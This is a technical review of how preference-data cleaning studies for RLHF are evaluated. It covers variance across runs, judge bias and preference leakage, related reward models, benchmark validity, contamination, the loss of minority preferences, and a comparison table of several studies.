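The benchmark gives one result for each cleaned corpus, with no error bars, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Adding more prompts would not change this. In response to the conference checklist's question about statistical significance, Yeh and Li point to the rewards from their additional reward models. Those rewards only show how much the reward models differ when scoring the same trained policies.

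The experiments with five base models can roughly substitute for repeated runs. The table shows the effect of majority-vote removal averaged over the five models, with an interval computed by treating them as a small sample.

| Corpus | Mean change in reward | 95% interval | Mean win-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +1.18 | 0.78 to 1.57 | 66% |
| UltraFeedback | +0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 | 66% |
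| PKU-SafeRLHF | +2.12 | 1.40 to 2.83 | 75% |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.05 | −0.35 to 0.24 | 64% |

The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are well above zero, but the other two changes could be due to chance. UltraFeedback's win-tie rate is as high as HH-RLHF's, so win-tie rates alone would have given a different impression. The intervals are still too narrow in one respect, because all five models were trained on the same cleaned data and scored by the same reward model.

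Choosing the best of several results also inflates the reported gains. For some methods, Yeh and Li report the result for the best of four removal rates. If all four were equally good, the highest win-tie rate would exceed the true value by about 3.5 points on average. For score-gap removal on UltraFeedback, the reported win-tie rate is 68%, but the average across the four removal rates is 62%.

Majority vote had the highest rewards of 13 methods on Llama-3-8B, so some of its lead there is probably luck too. On HelpSteer2, it gained 0.33 points with Llama-3-8B and lost an average of 0.15 with the other four models.

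The benchmark has no random subset as large as the cleaned corpus, but its other results help to rule out corpus size as the cause of the gains. Removing 10% to 40% of HH-RLHF by score gap or difficulty gap changed the reward by between −0.22 and +0.33 points, compared with +1.29 for majority vote. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same cuts changed it by between −0.45 and +0.79, compared with +2.16. If the committee removed no more than 40% of the pairs, the smaller corpus alone is unlikely to have produced gains this large. A random subset would still be a better control, because these cuts targeted particular kinds of pairs.

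### What if the same model cleans and judges?

In the model-judge methods, GPT-4o decided which pairs to remove or flip, and later scored the trained policies with the same prompt. If GPT-4o rates confident answers higher than people do, it will remove pairs that favour hesitant answers, then score the resulting policy higher for being more confident.

The results show no clear sign that GPT-4o's judgments were biased towards policies trained on data it had cleaned. The policy trained on HH-RLHF after GPT-4o's removals had a win-tie rate of only 49%, although its reward rose slightly, and the rate on HelpSteer2 was 47%. GPT-4o gave much higher win-tie rates to the policies trained on the committee's selection, so a bias towards its own cleaning can't explain the benchmark's main result.

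Preference leakage is the inflation of a policy's score when the judge is the model that produced its training data, or a closely related one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B, each write responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained a separate "student" on each teacher's responses and had all three teachers judge the students against one another.

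Take two students, A and B. Let a be A's win rate when its own teacher judges, and ā the average of that rate and A's win rate when B's teacher judges. Define b and b̄ the same way for B. The leakage score is

½ × ((a − ā)/ā + (b − b̄)/b̄)

If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. The table shows the scores for both student models, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

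| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These students imitated their teachers' responses, which is a much stronger influence than relabeling. In a setup closer to relabeling, Li and colleagues first tuned Mistral-7B on human-written data, sampled two responses for each prompt, had a teacher pick the better one, and trained with DPO. With GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 as teachers, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. If the two students are equally good on average, a score of 5.2% means each would win about 52.6% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 47.4% when the other teacher does.

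Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, so it should be smaller still when a model changes only some of the labels in a corpus. Even so, a bias of two or three points is larger than several of the gains in relabeling studies, such as the 1.5 points from relabeling every pair in HH-RLHF with a small annotator. That bias is much too small to explain a change from 55% to 75%. The 5.2% figure comes from only one pair of judges and one student model.

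Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check. The score measures only how differently two judges treat their students, so a score near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 are both unbiased or that they share the same preferences. Both had large scores when paired with Gemini-1.5, which fits the second explanation. If so, using Llama-3.3 to check a corpus that GPT-4o relabeled would miss much of the bias.

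The judges favour their own students' responses, apparently without recognizing them. They identified those responses at about the rate expected by chance, while a small classifier trained for the task matched 82.4% of responses to the right student. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, which cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Using checkable questions and removing style from the responses would therefore make an evaluation more trustworthy.

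### Reward models with common ancestors

The voting committee did not include the benchmark's gold reward models, which is why Yeh and Li call their main one, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, "held-out". But a gold model could still have been trained on the same data as the committee's members, and any bias they share would affect both the cleaning and the scoring.

Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. They trace most of the top models to the earlier Skywork-Reward series. URM shares a base model and training data with that series, and QRM, the second gold reward model, shares a base model with it. The committee includes an earlier Skywork model, another version of QRM, and two models, INF-ORM and GRM, that they link to Skywork's training data. So at least four of the six committee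 models are related to the main gold reward model.

The third gold reward model, OffsetBias, doesn't appear in either of these groups, so it is probably the most independent of the three. Its scores are also the best support for the results. Majority vote with removal ranks first on all four corpora under OffsetBias, and the OffsetBias and URM scores move in the same direction in 45 of the 52 cases. Across all three gold reward models and four corpora, majority vote with removal beat the uncleaned data in 11 of 12 comparisons.

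On UltraFeedback, QRM scored all 13 cleaned versions below the original, and URM and OffsetBias each scored only three of them above it. Going by these gold reward models, most of the methods made the policy slightly worse, even though every win-tie rate was above 50%.

Agreement between the gold reward models doesn't prove that people would agree with them. In tests by Liu and colleagues on PPE Preference, a set of 16,000 human comparisons from a public chatbot site, the three gold reward models matched the human choice 57% to 60% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. One committee member, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scores 94.4 on RewardBench but only 52.3 on these human comparisons, barely better than guessing.

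A scorer that is right on 60% of pairs can still be used to identify the better policy if its errors are random, but there is evidence that the errors follow a pattern. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, four committee members scored between 42% and 56%, and OffsetBias scored 57%. A policy trained on committee-cleaned data could therefore earn a higher reward partly by adopting a style that the reward models score highly.

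Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's judgments against people's by having both compare responses to 50 sampled HH-RLHF prompts, one from the policy trained on the original data and one from the policy trained on the majority-vote version. They describe the agreement (Cohen's kappa) as high but don't give its value. They also don't report how often people preferred the cleaned policy, which would have been direct evidence of improvement. Even if people and GPT-4o agreed on 80% of the sample, the margin of error would be 11 points.

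### What a high benchmark score predicts

Studies that train reward models usually report benchmark accuracy instead of evaluating a policy. This avoids the validation problem in HH-RLHF, where a model can score higher by reproducing faulty labels, but only if the benchmark still distinguishes good reward models from mediocre ones.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and the best open models score around 95, with a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Gains as small as the 0.4 points from ignoring outlying votes in HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence of improvement. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to more than 90 didn't consistently improve scores on newer benchmarks. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores were weakly or even inversely related to the quality of trained policies.

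Their own reward models show the problem on a small scale. For each model, the table compares the RewardBench score with the average over seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, and with the score of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained using that model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Seven-benchmark average | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
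| New Skywork, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| New Skywork, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 |

The earlier 8B model and the new 4B model are only 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, but the policies trained with them are 6.6 points apart. The seven-benchmark average ranks all four reward models in the same order as their policy scores, which supports using several benchmarks. But four related models are a small sample, and data that trains a better reward model can still train a worse policy under DPO, as happened with the new UltraFeedback pairs.

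Newer benchmarks also have weaknesses. Cao and colleagues found that clear style differences in their RM-Bench pairs made the labels easy to predict from attributes such as clarity and level of detail. For several judges, adjusting the weights of these attributes was enough to match the labels almost perfectly, so a model could score well by learning a simple rule about style. Leaving RM-Bench out of the average reduces the gain from Skywork's flipped pairs only from 2.8 to 2.7 points, so this weakness doesn't explain that gain.

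Most labels in these benchmarks come from models or automatic procedures, so Liu and colleagues also compared their reward models with human judgments on an internal set of held-out pairs.

| Model | Seven-benchmark average | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 74.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 72.1% |
| New Skywork, 1.7B | 75.2 | 71.0% |
| New Skywork, 4B | 77.8 | 75.6% |
| New Skywork, 8B | 85.8 | 81.2% |

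The 8B model's agreement with people was 6.9 points higher than GPT-4o's, which is good evidence that its benchmark lead isn't an artefact. That difference is too large to be chance if the set has more than about 300 pairs. But the smaller models did less well at agreeing with people than on the benchmarks. The 1.7B model leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points on the benchmark average but trails it by 3.3 points in agreement with people.

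The human evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, because it includes no reward model trained on the original labels. An internal set may also reflect the tastes of the team that built it. A stronger test would compare how often reward models trained with and without cleaning agree with people from outside the project.

### Overlap between training and test data

A reward model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the responses as well as the prompts for shared runs as short as five, used a language model to discard coincidental matches, and found no further contamination.

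This procedure catches copies and near-copies. It can miss reworded test questions, or a benchmark and a corpus that draw on the same kind of source without sharing any text. Missed overlap may have a limited effect on studies of cleaning, because it raises the scores of models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data alike. It matters more if the cleaning method keeps the overlapping pairs and removes others, which could easily happen because benchmark-like pairs tend to have a clear answer and committees rarely vote against such pairs.

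Some policy evaluations have a similar problem. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks where training on new UltraFeedback pairs produced the largest gains. If the researchers left those prompts in the training data, part of the gain could come from training on the test questions. The original pairs would have included the same questions, but the new pairs may have had better answers.

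### What cleaning may delete

Removing pairs changes how heavily a corpus represents each opinion. Suppose 70% of users prefer a cautious answer to some type of question and 30% prefer a direct one. In 100 such pairs with accurate labels, 70 favour caution and 30 favour directness. A detector trained on majority preferences wrongly flags 60% of the pairs favouring directness as mislabelled, and 10% of those favouring caution. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 63 for caution and 12 for directness, so caution's share rises from 70% to 84% although users' preferences haven't changed.

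Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that fits these labels grows from 0.85 to 1.66 points. A gold reward model that matches the majority's preferences will give the resulting policy a higher average reward, and a judge with the same preferences will favor its responses. Every measure in the study would then show an improvement, even though the 30% get answers they like less.

There is good evidence that disputed labels often reflect preferences like these. Cao and colleagues found that people, like model judges, often disagree more about which qualities matter most than about which response has more of each quality. They asked seven people to compare 21 pairs of responses on which model judges had disagreed. The people agreed with one another on the better response only 57.6% of the time, but on 92.8% of the separate comparisons of attributes such as specificity.

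The labels also reflect different priorities across corpora. Longer responses tended to win in one corpus and lose in another, so a single judge with a fixed length preference would contradict many reasonable labels in at least one of them.

Yeh and Li acknowledge this risk, as do Liu and colleagues, but neither study measured the loss. It could clearly occur in Liu and colleagues' pipeline, because their models marked about a quarter of the pairs as subjective and annotators gave priority to objective ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work study which pairs the pipeline discards and why.

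A corpus that records each annotator's choice separately, such as MultiPref, would let a developer test whether cleaning removes minority preferences as well as mistakes. The developer would train one reward model on the original pairs and another on the cleaned pairs, then compare how accurately each predicts the choices of annotators in the majority and in the minority. If cleaning removes only mistakes, accuracy should rise or stay the same for both groups. If it also removes minority preferences, accuracy should fall for the minority, even if the average rises.

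The mix of tasks needs a similar check. The committee often removed vague prompts from HelpSteer2. Such prompts may be poor training material, but real users write them. An average over all test prompts could hide a decline on vague prompts, so researchers should report those results separately.

### Who cleaned, who judged and what they controlled for

The table covers the main studies that retrained models on relabeled, reweighted or filtered data. An evaluation counts as independent if neither the scorer nor a closely related model helped judge the training pairs.

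| Study | Who judged the training pairs | Who scored the results | Independent? | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF | Original labels, GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 as judge | Partly; GPT-4 also supplied the evidence against the flagged labels | Ten slices of equal size |
| Yeh and Li | GPT-4o, reward models or text statistics | GPT-4o and three reward models, with a 50-example human check | Not for GPT-4o's cleaning; partly for the committees | Five base models and eight training algorithms |
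| Liu and colleagues | People with language models and search, then models alone | Seven benchmarks, people, and model judges for policies | Partly; GPT models helped to label both the training pairs and one benchmark | Uncleaned data and unguided cleaning in every round |
| Afzali and colleagues | Small models trained on 30% of the human labels | Mainly a Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Mostly | Human labels on the same pairs |
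| He and colleagues | Qwen, GPT and Gemini models | AlpacaEval 2.0's model judge | Partly; the benchmark's usual judge is a GPT-4 model | Random β and the best of three fixed values |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, with corrected corpus labels standing in for people | Held-out corpus labels and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes for policies, no for reward models | The same number of human labels on random pairs |
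| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Three to five people per pair | RewardBench | Yes, but they also used RewardBench to choose the saved models | Contested pairs and outlying votes kept or removed |
| Fujisawa et al. | The trained policy itself | GPT-4, and artificial flips with known answers | Yes | Known noise rates and several training methods |
| Djuhera and colleagues | A language model and a public reward model | 14 benchmarks | Mostly; they restored pairs after seeing benchmark scores | Eight base models and a result for each step |
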